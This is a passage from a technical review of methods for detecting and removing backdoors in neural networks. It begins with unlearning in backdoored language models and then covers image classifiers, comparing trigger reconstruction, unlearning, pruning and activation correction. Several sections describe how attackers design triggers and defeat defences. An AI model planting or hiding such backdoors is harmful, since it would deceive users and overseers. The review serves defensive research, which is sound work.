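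To detect shifting, the researchers measured how often the repaired model classified triggered texts correctly and compared this with the accuracy of a model retrained from scratch on clean data. Across five language models, three datasets and three attacks, TICU came closer to the retrained model than the best rival method in 30 of the 45 combinations. For LLaMA-2 on film reviews, with an attack that rewrites sentences into a rare grammatical form, TICU's accuracy differed from the retrained model's by 0.36 points, while the best rival's differed by 12.10. Both methods failed to repair Mistral on news topics after the same attack. TICU's model classified 46.8% of the rewritten texts correctly, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model.

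TICU needs more information than a post-training defender has. It estimates the trigger from poisoned training examples, which a separate clustering method must find first. It also trains on the clean dataset from which the attacker built the poisoned one (5,823 to 8,000 texts). Its loss could use a reconstructed trigger instead, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Searching and retraining together

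Neural Cleanse and BAERASER search for triggers class by class and then retrain. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, combine the two steps in one problem:

min over θ, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C: (1/n) Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

The inner search looks for one perturbation δ, shared by all n clean images, that makes the model with weights θ predict the correct labels yᵢ as badly as possible. The outer step changes the weights so that the model gets those images right despite the perturbation. The method, I-BAU, then repeats the search because the old perturbation no longer does the most damage. It works without identifying the target class, so it needs no detection test. It assumes only a limit C on the trigger's size, which the researchers set to an L2 norm of 10. They found that a generous limit had no discernible effect on clean accuracy.

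Simply alternating between the two steps gave erratic results over 20 runs. One reason is that each retraining step treated the perturbation as fixed, although a change in the weights also changes which perturbation the search will find. If H is the average loss, the full effect of the weights is

dH/dθ = ∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ × ∂H/∂δ

Ordinary training uses the first term. The second would vanish if the search had reached a true maximum inside the size limit, because ∂H/∂δ would then be zero. In practice the search stops early, so the second term is useful. Computing dδ/dθ exactly would take too much computation, so I-BAU approximates it in a few iterations. The result is the "implicit hypergradient" of the title.

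With 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, I-BAU reduced the success rates of seven attacks to between 3.4% and 18.3%, while Neural Cleanse left them between 6.0% and 46.9%. The difference was larger when the attacker targeted many classes. In one test, the trigger made the model assign each image to the class after its true one, so all ten classes were targets. Neural Cleanse left an attack success rate of 82.88%, while I-BAU left 10.46% but lowered accuracy by six points. In another test, with seven triggers for seven targets, Neural Cleanse detected no trigger. I-BAU reduced the average attack success rate from 98.4% to 13.0%, but accuracy fell from 86.0% to 77.4%. Neural Cleanse might have done better here if the researchers had patched every class without relying on detection, as Wang and colleagues had done.

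I-BAU also needs little data. Against the Trojan Watermark trigger, 100 clean images were enough to reduce the attack success rate from 99.96% to 4.00%, though accuracy dropped from 84.9% to 76.9%. Neural Cleanse had no effect with so few images. On the traffic signs, I-BAU took 8 seconds on average to bring an attack's success rate below 20%, while Neural Cleanse took 31 minutes because it had to search 43 classes.

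### Training a small correction

Retraining every weight on a few images can damage abilities that have nothing to do with the backdoor. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, leave the original weights W unchanged and train a *low-rank adapter*, a correction built from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. A correction built from two matrices, B (512 × 8) and A (8 × 512), has only 8,192. Across the tested models, the repair changed between 8,000 and 16,000 numbers, compared with 8 to 87 million for methods that retrain the whole network.

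The defender fits a test adapter for each class and compares the resulting weight changes to identify a suspected target class. The defender then reconstructs a patch for that class using the same objective as Neural Cleanse, starting from several random points and keeping the smallest mask. If the mask is compact, the defender adds the patch to clean images, keeps their correct labels, and trains the adapter on both the patched and unaltered images. If the mask is large and diffuse, the reconstruction has probably failed, so the defender fine-tunes on clean images alone. The mask was compact in about 71% of settings.

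The second route relies on clean images, which had almost no effect on Wang and colleagues' poisoned models. Arazzi and Nocera argue that ordinary training does disturb a trigger spread over the whole picture, because such a trigger, unlike a small square, relies on many of the features that clean images also use.

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but needs clean images equal to 5% of the training set. In tests on four image datasets, when the detection step had found the right class, the attack success rate after repair averaged 19.9%, with a median of 9.7%, because most repairs worked well and a few failed badly. For patches on CIFAR-100, the average was 46.1%. Clean accuracy averaged 78.2%. In the same tests, I-BAU lowered the attack success rate further, to 8.3%, but its clean accuracy averaged 54.6%.

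Mistakes in detection did little harm if they involved a single class. The method wrongly repaired 12 of 48 clean models, which lost an average of 2.7 points. However, a backdoored CIFAR-10 model lost 17.4 points after unlearning a trigger for all ten classes, compared with 0.1 for the true target alone. Patching every class may therefore be more harmful than Wang and colleagues' false alarms suggest, although a small adapter has less capacity for ten corrections than a whole network.

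### What would complete unlearning mean?

A low attack success rate does not show that a repaired model behaves like one that never had a backdoor. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, make that the goal. They call unlearning complete if

f_repaired(x) = f_clean(x) and f_repaired(x′) = f_clean(x′)

for every clean input x and every input x′ with the trigger, where f_clean is the model that training on clean data alone would have produced. The second condition rules out trigger shifting as well as the original attack. The researchers wanted a stricter standard because attackers can often reactivate a backdoor after a repair that looks successful. A defender can't check the definition directly, since that would take the clean model.

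Unlearning should use altered images that the backdoored model assigns to the target class but a clean model would still classify correctly. An ordinary trigger search enforces only the first requirement. The antler-shaped patch for "deer" met that requirement, but training a model to ignore antlers would harm its recognition of real deer.

Since the clean model is missing, Zhu and colleagues use the model under repair as a stand-in. Their method, BI-BAU, alternates between two steps.

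1. Alter clean images so that the original backdoored model assigns them to the target class while the current model still assigns them to the correct one.
2. Train the current model on the altered images with their correct labels and on clean images, with a penalty on changes to weights that matter for clean images.

At the start the two models are identical, so the requirements in the first step conflict. As the repair proceeds, the current model should become a better substitute for the clean one. The researchers call this *blind inversion*, which means reconstructing an unknown input when part of the process that produced the observations is also unknown. If the defender doesn't know the target class, the first step only requires the backdoored model to predict any label other than the correct one. BI-BAU therefore doesn't need to be given the trigger or the target class. In the tests,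 it used clean images amounting to 5% of the training set.

On CIFAR-10, the version without a known target reduced the average success rate of eight attacks from 99.64% to 1.41%, while clean accuracy fell from 89.91% to 85.60%. Neural Cleanse kept accuracy at 89.17% but left an average success rate of 28.06%, mostly from two attacks that poison images without changing their labels. It removed simple patches almost completely. In a second test with ten attacks, Zhu and colleagues found that retraining on the attackers' real triggers worked better than BI-BAU. The real triggers left an average success rate of 0.44% and an accuracy of 87.35%, compared with 3.91% and 84.18% for BI-BAU.

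Here I-BAU kept an accuracy of 86.78% but left an average attack success rate of 33.77%, quite different from its results in Arazzi and Nocera's tests. The two studies used different attacks, datasets and networks, and the result probably also depends on how long and how strongly the defender retrains. A method's accuracy and attack success rate in one study are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another model.

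BI-BAU performs worst when the backdoor and the ordinary task rely on the same features. Zhu and colleagues designed two attacks that train the network to give triggered images nearly the same internal features as genuine images of the target class. BI-BAU still reduced their success rates to 2.3% and 9.6%, but clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%.

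## Can a model be repaired without retraining?

Retraining on a small clean sample often lowers accuracy, because it adjusts millions of weights to fit a few images. A defender who has reconstructed the trigger can instead observe what a triggered input does inside the network, then reject inputs that have the same effect, switch off the neurons involved, or cancel the effect without changing the trained weights.

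### Filtering inputs

Wang and colleagues built a filter that monitors the network's second-to-last layer. It uses the 1% of neurons whose activation rises most when the defender adds the reconstructed patch to clean images. The filter averages the activation of these neurons for each incoming image and flags the image if the average is above a threshold. The defender uses clean images to set the threshold, based on how many false alarms are acceptable. The system can reject a flagged image or give it a safe default label while the defender works on a lasting repair.

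The researchers tested the filter on equal numbers of clean images and images with the attacker's real trigger. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of the triggered ones in each of the four models trained on poisoned data. In the two Trojan Attack models, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%, probably because their reconstructed patches activate largely different neurons from the real triggers.

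If attacks are rare, a filter with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag mostly clean inputs. Suppose one input in 10,000 carries the trigger. Among a million inputs, the filter would flag nearly all of the 100 triggered ones, along with about 50,000 clean ones. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but on the Trojan Attack models it let many more triggered images through.

### Switching neurons off

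*Pruning* a neuron means permanently setting its output to zero. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the same layer by how much more active they were with the reconstructed patch than without it, and pruned them starting with the highest-ranked. They stopped when the reconstructed patch no longer worked, so the procedure doesn't require the real trigger. It also takes little computation, since the defender mostly runs images through the network.

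In the traffic-sign model, pruning 30% of the layer's neurons brought the real trigger's success rate close to zero and reduced accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. The top 1% of neurons alone are enough to activate the backdoor, but Wang and colleagues explain that so many must be pruned because lower-ranked neurons can still activate it once the top ones are gone.

How well pruning works also depends on the layer. In the YouTube face model, the second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, and many of them contribute to both the backdoor and ordinary recognition. Pruning there reduced the attack success rate to 1.6%, but accuracy fell from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked better. In all four poisoned models, removing at most 8% of its neurons brought the attack success rate below 1% and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 points. A defender could find such a layer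 by trying several and measuring clean accuracy and the reconstructed patch's success rate for each.

A defender can measure the success rate of the reconstructed trigger but not of the real one, and in Trojan Square the two differed widely. After the researchers had pruned 30% of the neurons, the reconstructed patch worked on only 10.1% of images, but the real trigger still worked on 87.3%. Pruning therefore needs a more faithful copy of the trigger than detection does. A small, effective patch is enough to reveal the target class, but a patch that guides pruning has to use the same neurons as the real trigger. In Trojan Square, the two had few of their most important neurons in common. Unlearning did much better on this model, although most of its effect there came from retraining on clean images.

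Even an accurate copy of the trigger may not be enough to repair the model. Faint triggers that cover the whole image tend to change the activations of most neurons moderately, so there may be no small group of neurons to remove.

### Moving the activations back

In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) adjust all the neurons instead of removing some. Their method builds on the observation that a trigger shifts a backdoored network's activations in a similar direction on every image. For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, they compared second-to-last-layer activations with and without the patch. The average KL divergence between the two distributions was 0.002 in a clean network and 0.32 in backdoored ones.

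The defender can add the reconstructed trigger to clean images, measure this shift, and then reverse it. Suppose a neuron's activations on stop signs have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 without the trigger, and a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.5 with it. Replacing each triggered activation z with (z − 6)/0.5 restores the original mean and standard deviation. An activation of 7.5, one standard deviation above the triggered mean, becomes 3, which is one standard deviation above the clean mean.

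Real activations seldom follow a bell curve, so matching these two numbers is not always enough. The general form of the correction is

h(z) = max(min((z − μ)/σ, ω), υ)

Here μ and σ shift and rescale the activation, while ω and υ are its upper and lower limits. To choose these four values, the defender divides the range of activations into narrow intervals and counts how many clean and how many triggered activations fall into each. A gradient search then makes the two sets of counts as similar as possible for every neuron in every layer. A count has no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with a smooth approximation, as in the additive trigger search.

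Many networks already contain most of this machinery. A *batch-normalisation* layer subtracts a stored mean from each activation, divides by a stored standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Li and colleagues changed only the stored means and standard deviations in their experiments, so they called the method batch normalisation alteration (BNA). It adjusted fewer than 10,000 numbers in a network with about 11 million trained weights. The journal version, *Correcting the distribution of batch normalization signals for Trojan mitigation* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), reports that this took less than three minutes on one graphics processor.

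The correction suits images that carry the trigger, so the defender also keeps the original network for images without it. Each new image goes through the following steps.

1. The original network classifies the image. If the answer is not a suspected target class, it stands.
2. If the answer is a suspected target class, the corrected network classifies the image as well.
3. If the two networks agree, the answer stands. If they disagree, the system flags the image as triggered and uses the corrected network's answer.

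### Why should the true class come back?

Li and colleagues prove a theorem about a much simpler case. It has two classes, and the images of each form a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. The trigger moves the cloud of the source class. The network has one hidden layer with batch normalisation but no nonlinear step.

For an additive trigger ε, the reason the correction works fits on one line. If a neuron has weights w and a stored mean m, the correction changes the stored mean to m + w·ε. For an image x with the trigger, the neuron then computes

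w·(x + ε) − (m + w·ε) = w·x − m

This is what it would have computed without the trigger, so the trigger does not change the network's answer.

The theorem extends this to partial corrections. As the defender moves the stored values towards the fully corrected ones, the probability that a triggered image gets its true class rises steadily until, at full correction, it equals the network's accuracy on clean images of the source class. The proof assumes that the network is right more than half the time on each class, that the attack succeeds more than half the time, and that triggered images vary no more than clean ones.

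These conditions are mild, but the setting is restrictive. The theorem assumes that the exact shift is known and that the network has no nonlinear step, which makes its scores a linear function of the image. In a deep network, a defender can match each neuron's distribution separately without restoring each image's original activations. The case for BNA in real networks therefore depends on experiments.

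### How it compares with retraining

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and six kinds of trigger. Li and colleagues tested each trigger in two attacks, one that made the network assign every triggered image to a single target class and one that made it assign each image to the class after its true one. They trained five networks for each of the twelve combinations and gave the defender 100 clean images per class. They also searched for the training settings that gave the rival methods their best results.

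The competing methods included Neural Cleanse and I-BAU. ANP prunes the neurons that cause the most errors when disturbed. NAD and ARGD fine-tune a copy of the network on clean images, then train the original to imitate the copy's internal patterns. The left half of the table shows averages over the twelve settings, and the right half shows results for a single-target patch trigger when the defender had only ten clean images per class. "True class" is the percentage of triggered images that the repaired model classified correctly.

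| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success | True class | Clean accuracy (10 images) | Attack success (10 images) | True class (10 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 91.0 | 90.8 | 4.1 | 91.2 | 95.7 | 4.0 |
| Neural Cleanse | 87.6 | 2.6 | 83.2 | 88.5 | 25.3 | 68.4 |
| I-BAU | 87.1 | 10.1 | 74.9 | 85.4 | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| ANP | 84.4 | 15.2 | 66.9 | 64.6 | 1.2 | 63.2 |
| NAD | 88.5 | 10.9 | 75.9 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 10.1 |
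| ARGD | 87.4 | 3.2 | 83.2 | 49.5 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| BNA | 89.2 | 1.3 | 87.4 | 90.3 | 1.9 | 88.1 |

With 100 images per class, BNA did modestly better than Neural Cleanse. With ten per class, BNA did about as well as before, while every competing method either left the backdoor partly active or lost a lot of accuracy. The difference was even larger on photographs of 18 people, with ten clean images of each. Neural Cleanse left the attack success rate at 96.9%, while BNA reduced it to 0.5%, and the repaired model correctly identified 88.9% of faces containing the trigger.

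Li and colleagues argue that retraining can't return more triggered images to their true classes than the retrained model gets right on clean images, and that a small sample lowers this limit. BNA instead tries to match the suspect network's own activations on clean images. Their measurements fit this argument, since for four of the six triggers Neural Cleanse brought the clean and triggered distributions closer together than BNA did but still returned fewer images to their true classes.

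BNA loses accuracy mainly on the target class. In the single-target tests, it caught at least 98.7% of triggered images but wrongly flagged between 11% and 20% of clean images from the target class. This class made up only a tenth of the test set, so overall accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.3 points. A user who cares about that class would notice a bigger difference. When every class was a target, any image could need the second network's prediction, and accuracy fell by up to 4.9 points.

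Recovery was poor for two triggers that cover the whole picture. With a faint cartoon cat blended into the image, BNA reduced the attack success rate to 12.8% and returned 62.5% of images to their true classes. With a wave pattern, it reduced the attack success rate to 1.6% but returned only 33.6%. Nearly two thirds of the images with the wave pattern ended up in a wrong class that the attacker hadn't chosen. The attack success rate doesn't measure this trigger shifting. None of the rival methods recovered more.

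An attacker might try to prevent the shift in internal activations that BNA corrects. Li and colleagues tested BNA against a published attack that trains the network to give clean and triggered images similar activations. Some shift remained, and BNA reduced the attack success rate from 99.8% to 0.7%. The repaired network assigned 85.0% of triggered images to their true classes.

### Should the defender repair every model?

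I-BAU, ANP, NAD and ARGD don't test for a backdoor first, so a defender would apply them to clean models too. Li and colleagues object that this wastes computation and can damage a clean model. On a clean CIFAR-10 network, ANP lowered accuracy by 18.8 points, I-BAU by 6.8, ARGD by 3.4 and NAD by 0.6. Neural Cleanse and BNA didn't lower it at all, because the detector found no backdoor and the defender left the network alone.

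The loss of clean accuracy varies a lot between studies. In *InstantForget*, Yu (2026) repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with four methods that need no detection test. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points, NAD by 1.3, NPD by 2.3 and I-BAU by 2.9. These repairs did less damage but were also less thorough, leaving average attack success rates between 33.0% and 57.4%.

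Checking for a backdoor first avoids damaging clean models with unnecessary repairs only if the detector is reliable, and testing it on one clean network gives little evidence of how often it raises false alarms. Neural Cleanse's original test, for example, raised many false alarms in later studies. Missing a backdoor is more serious than a false alarm, because the backdoor stays fully active.

Li and colleagues also set up their own detector using knowledge of the trigger that a real defender wouldn't have. They flagged a pair of classes if its score was more than seven median absolute deviations from the median, but lowered this threshold to three for a trigger that slightly warps the image. They also used the patch search for patches and the additive search for fainter triggers.

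In one network, the detector flagged a false class pair as well as the true one. The patch size was 3.02 for the true pair and 7.95 for the false pair. The researchers then searched for a single patch that worked on both source classes and found one of size 27.18. A trigger planted for both classes should have produced a small shared patch, so they discarded the false pair. A defender can repeat this check without knowing the trigger.

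Repairing only the models that a detector flags makes the most sense when nearly all models are clean and the detector rarely misses a backdoor. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor and the detector misses a tenth of those, one model in a thousand goes into use with a working backdoor. Repairing every model might prevent some of those cases, but it would reduce the accuracy of the 99 clean models in every hundred. The better policy depends on how much harm a working backdoor could do. BNA can only be used after detection, because it requires the target class and the trigger. A false alarm might do limited harm under BNA, since the second network is used only for images assigned to the suspected class, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

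### Resetting features without a trigger

Some methods change activations without reconstructing a trigger. *UNIT*, by Cheng, Shen and colleagues, estimates a tight distribution of activations for each neuron and suppresses unusually large values. InstantForget, which Yu published in June 2026, works on the features in the network's last layer before classification. In the main test network, these features form a vector h of 512 numbers for each image.

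From 2,000 clean images, the defender calculates the average features μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how the features vary together. Each new image then gets a score:

s(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This is the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, in which a deviation counts for more if clean images vary little in that direction. The defender sets a threshold that 10% of clean images exceed. If an image's score is above this threshold, InstantForget replaces the image's features with the average features of clean images from all classes except the target. The defender must therefore know the target class, which reconstructing the trigger could reveal.

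Yu tested the method on CIFAR-10 networks with four triggers. It lowered the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 7.1%, well below the rates for the four repair methods Yu compared it with. Most of the remaining successes came from the warping trigger, which still worked on 27.7% of images. Clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%, and accuracy on the target class fell from 96.9% to 84.7%.

InstantForget stops the network from putting triggered images in the attacker's class, but unlike BNA, it does not recover their true classes. It gives every flagged image the same replacement features, so the network puts them all in the same class, which is correct for a given image only by chance. When Yu reset every image, flagged or not, clean accuracy was 9.8%, about what always giving the same answer would score on ten equally common classes.

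Yu also tested whether simply deleting the trigger's effect from the last layer would work. Given matching images with and without the real trigger, Yu found the main direction in which the trigger moved the features and removed that component. The patch trigger's success rate fell to 13.9%, but the other three still worked on 68.3% to 94.1% of images. The trigger's direction was almost parallel to the one the network uses to recognise the target class. Removing it lowers the target's score, but the prediction changes only if

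m < δ_t + δ_o

where m is the target's lead over the next class, δ_t is the fall in the target's score, and δ_o is the rise in the best score among the other classes. If the target leads by 10 points, a fall of 6 and a rise of 2 still leave it ahead. BNA may do better because it moves activations back towards their clean values throughout the network, whereas this edit deletes one component at the end.

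InstantForget's gate needs only clean images, but Yu used triggered images, which a real defender wouldn't have, to choose its general settings. The same settings worked on six of eight network designs. On the other two, VGG16-BN and EfficientNet-B0, the gate flagged only 10% and 27% of triggered images, and the attacks still succeeded on 89.1% and 72.0%. An attacker who controls training can also defeat the reset. Yu trained networks to keep triggered features close to the clean average while still assigning them to the target class. The gate flagged 96.9% of the triggered images, but resetting their features no longer moved them out of the target class, so the attack success rate stayed at 99.6%.

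## What if the trigger is neither an added pattern nor a patch?

The additive search and the patch search each assume a formula for how the trigger changes an image, but an attacker doesn't have to follow either one. If the trigger works differently, the pattern found for the target class may be no smaller than those found for other classes. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) measured how much this mismatch reduces Neural Cleanse's detection rate. They trained twenty CIFAR-10 networks with each of three triggers. Neural Cleanse detected 19 of the backdoors that used a patch, 8 of those that slightly warped the image, and 2 of those that applied an Instagram-style photo filter.

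Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that running a separate search for each known kind of trigger could not cover every possible trigger, because someone who edits images digitally can insert one in an unlimited number of ways. Several groups have therefore looked for searches that assume less about how the trigger enters the image.

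### Blended, warped and input-dependent triggers

A *blended* trigger mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image. Li and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon at a strength of 15%:

x′ = 0.85x + 0.15u

Where the cartoon is white (255), a bright pixel at 200 rises by 8 levels and a dark pixel at 20 rises by 35, so no fixed perturbation can reproduce the trigger. A mask of zeros and ones doesn't describe it either, since every pixel keeps most of its own colour. But Neural Cleanse allows mask entries between 0 and 1, so a mask of 0.15 everywhere reproduces the trigger exactly. On a 32 × 32 image, that mask has size 154, and the search can still detect the backdoor if clean classes need larger masks.

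A *warped* trigger moves pixels instead of recolouring them. The best-known version, WaNet, distorts a photograph as if it were printed on a rubber sheet and pulled slightly at several points. If the warp shifts a row of pixels with the values 10, 10, 10, 200, 200, 200 half a pixel to the left, the third pixel becomes 105, halfway between 10 and 200, and the others stay the same. In an image with the edge somewhere else, a different pixel changes, and in a patch of plain sky nothing changes. So no fixed pattern of pixel values describes the warp, even though it is the same every time.

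To make an *input-dependent* trigger, the attacker trains a generator network to draw a different trigger for each image, with a penalty if two images get the same one. A stop sign might get a few coloured strokes on the left, and a yield sign different strokes near the top. The defender has no single pattern to reconstruct.

Li and colleagues point out that even an opaque sticker changes each image differently, because the change at a covered pixel depends on its original colour. These changes may still have a similar effect inside the network, since it has to recognise all of them as the trigger. Most of the newer methods look for that shared effect.

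### Searching among internal features

In 2022, Wang, Mei and colleagues presented FeatureRE in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. They reasoned that because a trigger works whatever else the picture shows, it should set some of the network's internal features to nearly the same values every time, and those features should decide the answer regardless of the others. In tests on six kinds of attack, the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor had similar activations on most triggered images, but not on clean ones.

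FeatureRE splits the network in two. Part A turns an image into a list of features, a, and part B turns the features into a class. The method then applies the patch formula to the features:

a′ = (1 − m) × a + m × t

Here m selects features instead of pixels, and t holds the values that the trigger gives them. This search alone would be too easy to satisfy. Pixel values have natural limits but features don't, so extreme values of t could force B to give almost any answer. FeatureRE therefore also trains an image-to-image network F, and takes t from the average features of the images that F produces. The search minimises the loss for the suspected target class under three constraints:

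- F(x) must stay close to the original image x;
- the selected features must vary little from one altered image to the next;
- m may select only about 5% of the features.

The defender reports a backdoor if overwriting the selected features moves more than 80% of clean images into the target class.

With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE detected all 20 CIFAR-10 backdoors that used a patch, 18 of 20 that used a filter, 18 of 20 that used a warp and 19 of 20 with input-dependent triggers. It wrongly flagged one of 20 clean networks in each test. K-Arm, which searches for patches, also detected all 20 patch backdoors, but it detected none of the filter backdoors, nine of the warp backdoors and two of the input-dependent ones. To repair a network, the defender reverses the sign of every selected feature. Over five combinations of dataset and trigger, this cut the average attack success rate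 from 96.76% to 0.26% and barely affected clean accuracy.

An attacker who controls training can try to mix the trigger's features with ordinary ones. In a test of this attack with a patch backdoor, FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The attack also lowered the model's accuracy on clean inputs from 94.3% to 87.4%, which could make a user suspicious.

### Learning how the trigger enters the image

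UNICORN, from largely the same researchers, keeps the patch formula but applies it after converting the image into some other representation:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) × φ(x) + m × u)

The function φ turns pixels into another set of numbers, and φ⁻¹ turns those numbers back into pixels. If φ leaves the pixels unchanged, the formula describes an ordinary patch. If φ separated an image's colour tones from its shapes, a photo filter would be a patch on the tones. The defender doesn't know which φ suits the attacker's trigger, so they train one network to act as φ and another to act as φ⁻¹, while also adjusting m and u.

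Two flexible networks could turn a stop sign into a picture of a speed-limit sign, which would fool any model. To prevent this, UNICORN requires that converting an image and then converting it back return almost the same image, and it lets the mask cover only about 10% of the new representation. The altered image must also score at least 0.85 on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1.

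The last constraint resembles the idea behind FeatureRE. This constraint requires the network to still choose the target class when the features that the trigger appears to control come from one image and all the other features come from a different image. When Wang and colleagues made this swap with a real patch trigger, the network chose the target class 95% of the time. On one network design, the reconstructed triggers worked on 94% of test images with the constraint and 65% without it. But adding it to Neural Cleanse raised the success rate of a reconstructed filter trigger only from 64% to 70%, so the learned conversion is needed too.

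In the researchers' own tests, UNICORN's reconstructed triggers worked on 95.6% of images on average, across eight kinds of trigger. It detected 19 of 20 patch backdoors, all 20 filter backdoors and 18 of 20 warp backdoors, with one false alarm in 20 clean networks. It took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. Li and colleagues note that the computation required would rise sharply if the attacker used only one source class. The defender would then need two networks for each of the 90 class pairs in CIFAR-10.

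A high success rate is weak evidence of a backdoor when the search is this flexible. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *BAN* that UNICORN, with its default settings, could mislead every model they tried, so it flagged all the clean ones. After they adjusted the settings, it still flagged 20 of 60 clean models.

### Looking for agreement between images

Li and colleagues' method, CEPA, needs no extra networks. It gives every clean image x its own perturbation δₓ and requires only that these perturbations have a similar effect inside the network. If f(x) is the list of features at one layer, the search for target class t minimises

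(1/N) Σ [−log p_t(x + δₓ) + λ‖f(x + δₓ) − f(x) − μ‖²]

where μ is a single change in the features that all N images share. The search alternates between adjusting each δₓ by gradient descent and setting μ to the average change. As in the additive search, the perturbations start at zero, which helps to keep them small.

Without the term containing μ, the search would return an ordinary adversarial example for each image. A toy example with two images and two features shows how the term helps distinguish a backdoored class from a clean one. In a clean class, the perturbations might change the features by (3, 0) and (0, 3). The average change is (1.5, 1.5), which has length 2.1, and each change is also 2.1 away from it, so the ratio of distance to length is 1. In a backdoored class, the changes might be (5, 1) and (5, −1). The average is then (5, 0), and each change is only 1 away from it, so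 the ratio is 0.2. The defender calculates this ratio and the length of μ for every class, then applies the median test from Neural Cleanse. A target class should have an unusually small ratio and an unusually long μ, because backdoored networks tend to react very strongly to their triggers.

The evidence for CEPA is thin. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues tested one network for each of four triggers and one clean network. At the fifth layer, the length of μ gave anomaly indices of 27.5 for the patch, between 7.1 and 7.5 for the warped, blended and chessboard triggers, and 0.5 for the clean network. At the thirteenth layer, the chessboard trigger scored only 0.2, while the clean network's ratio scored 2.02, just above the usual threshold. Li and colleagues suggest searching several layers and reporting a backdoor if any score reaches 2, a rule that would have flagged their clean network.

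CEPA is also slow. On CIFAR-10 it took about two hours with 90 images, while training the network had taken twenty minutes. On CIFAR-100 it took about 40 hours with 198 images.

### Starting from the correct answers

A defender has no examples of the trigger, but does have clean images, which show what the network uses to answer correctly. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, therefore begin with the ordinary features and look for the trigger among the rest. Their method, BTI-DBF, chooses a mask m over the features to minimise

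loss(B(m × a), y) − loss(B((1 − m) × a), y)

where a holds the features of a clean image and y is its correct label. The selected features should be enough for a correct answer, and the remaining ones should lead to a wrong answer.

BTI-DBF then trains a generator that alters images slightly, so that the selected features stay nearly the same and the others change as much as possible. Neither step uses a suspected target class, so the defender doesn't have to search class by class. Instead, the defender takes the target to be the class that the network most often assigns to the altered images.

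On CIFAR-10, this found the right target in at least 98% of runs for each of six triggers, including warped and input-dependent ones, and took about a minute. Without the mask, the figure fell to between 22% and 68%. To repair the network, the researchers retrained it on the generator's images with correct labels, updated the generator, and repeated the process. No attack then succeeded on more than 7.9% of CIFAR-10 images, and clean accuracy fell by less than five points. In another version, a second generator learns to undo the first one's changes and cleans each incoming image, leaving the network unchanged. This reduced attack success to 3.7% or less and lowered accuracy by up to 5.4 points.

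### The mask that selects everything

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues found that the first step of BTI-DBF has a trivial solution, a mask whose entries are all 1. Part B of the network then receives all the features, so the first loss is about as low as it can be. The remaining features are all zero and give B no information, so the second loss is about 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10), the loss from an even guess among ten classes. This mask scores well on the difference between the losses, but it hasn't separated the features and leaves the generator none to change.

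This happened in practice on networks with 8,192 features, where the mask's entries added up to 8,054 for a patch trigger and 8,118 for a blended one. Adding a penalty λ‖m‖₁, as Neural Cleanse does for its patches, reduced the sums to 2,259 and 2,085. The penalty needs careful tuning. In one example, the mask's size fell from 7,898 at λ = 0.7 to 597 at λ = 0.8. A defender can choose λ by watching the size of the mask, without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

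Their own method, also called BAN, uses the corrected mask but alters the network's weights instead of the image. It multiplies each neuron's weights by a factor close to 1, chosen to cause as many mistakes on clean images as possible. The mistakes are spread across the classes in a clean network, but many go to the target class in a backdoored one because the backdoor makes the network easier to push towards that class. The defender then keeps only the features outside the mask and checks whether the network assigns most images to one class. BAN can therefore identify the target class without producing a trigger to inspect.

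### How the methods compare

The table shows how many networks each method flagged in a test by Xu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with twenty networks of each kind. The ideal result is 0 in the "Clean" column and 20 in the others. The last column is for a trigger that reduces the number of colours in the image.

| Method | Clean | Patch | Blended | Warped | Input-dependent | Fewer colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
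| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 20 | 20 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 2 | 14 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| UNICORN | 6 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 11 | 17 |
| BTI-DBF, original | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 19 | 20 |
| BTI-DBF, corrected | 0 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| BAN | 0 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Neural Cleanse did at least as well as the newer methods on patches and blended triggers. Xu and colleagues suggest that a simple patch affects the internal features less strongly than a warp does, so a search designed for strong effects can miss it. A defender with the resources has good reason to run a patch search as well.

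The newer methods are harder to rank because results differ widely between studies. BTI-DBF found the right target in every run for patches and blended triggers in its original tests, but here it flagged only 5 and 0 of 20 networks. FeatureRE caught 19 of 20 input-dependent backdoors in its original tests and 15 here, but in the BTI-DBF experiments it named the right target in only 22% of runs. Settings explain part of the variation. In the BAN experiments, FeatureRE did not work even on patches until its constraints were loosened.

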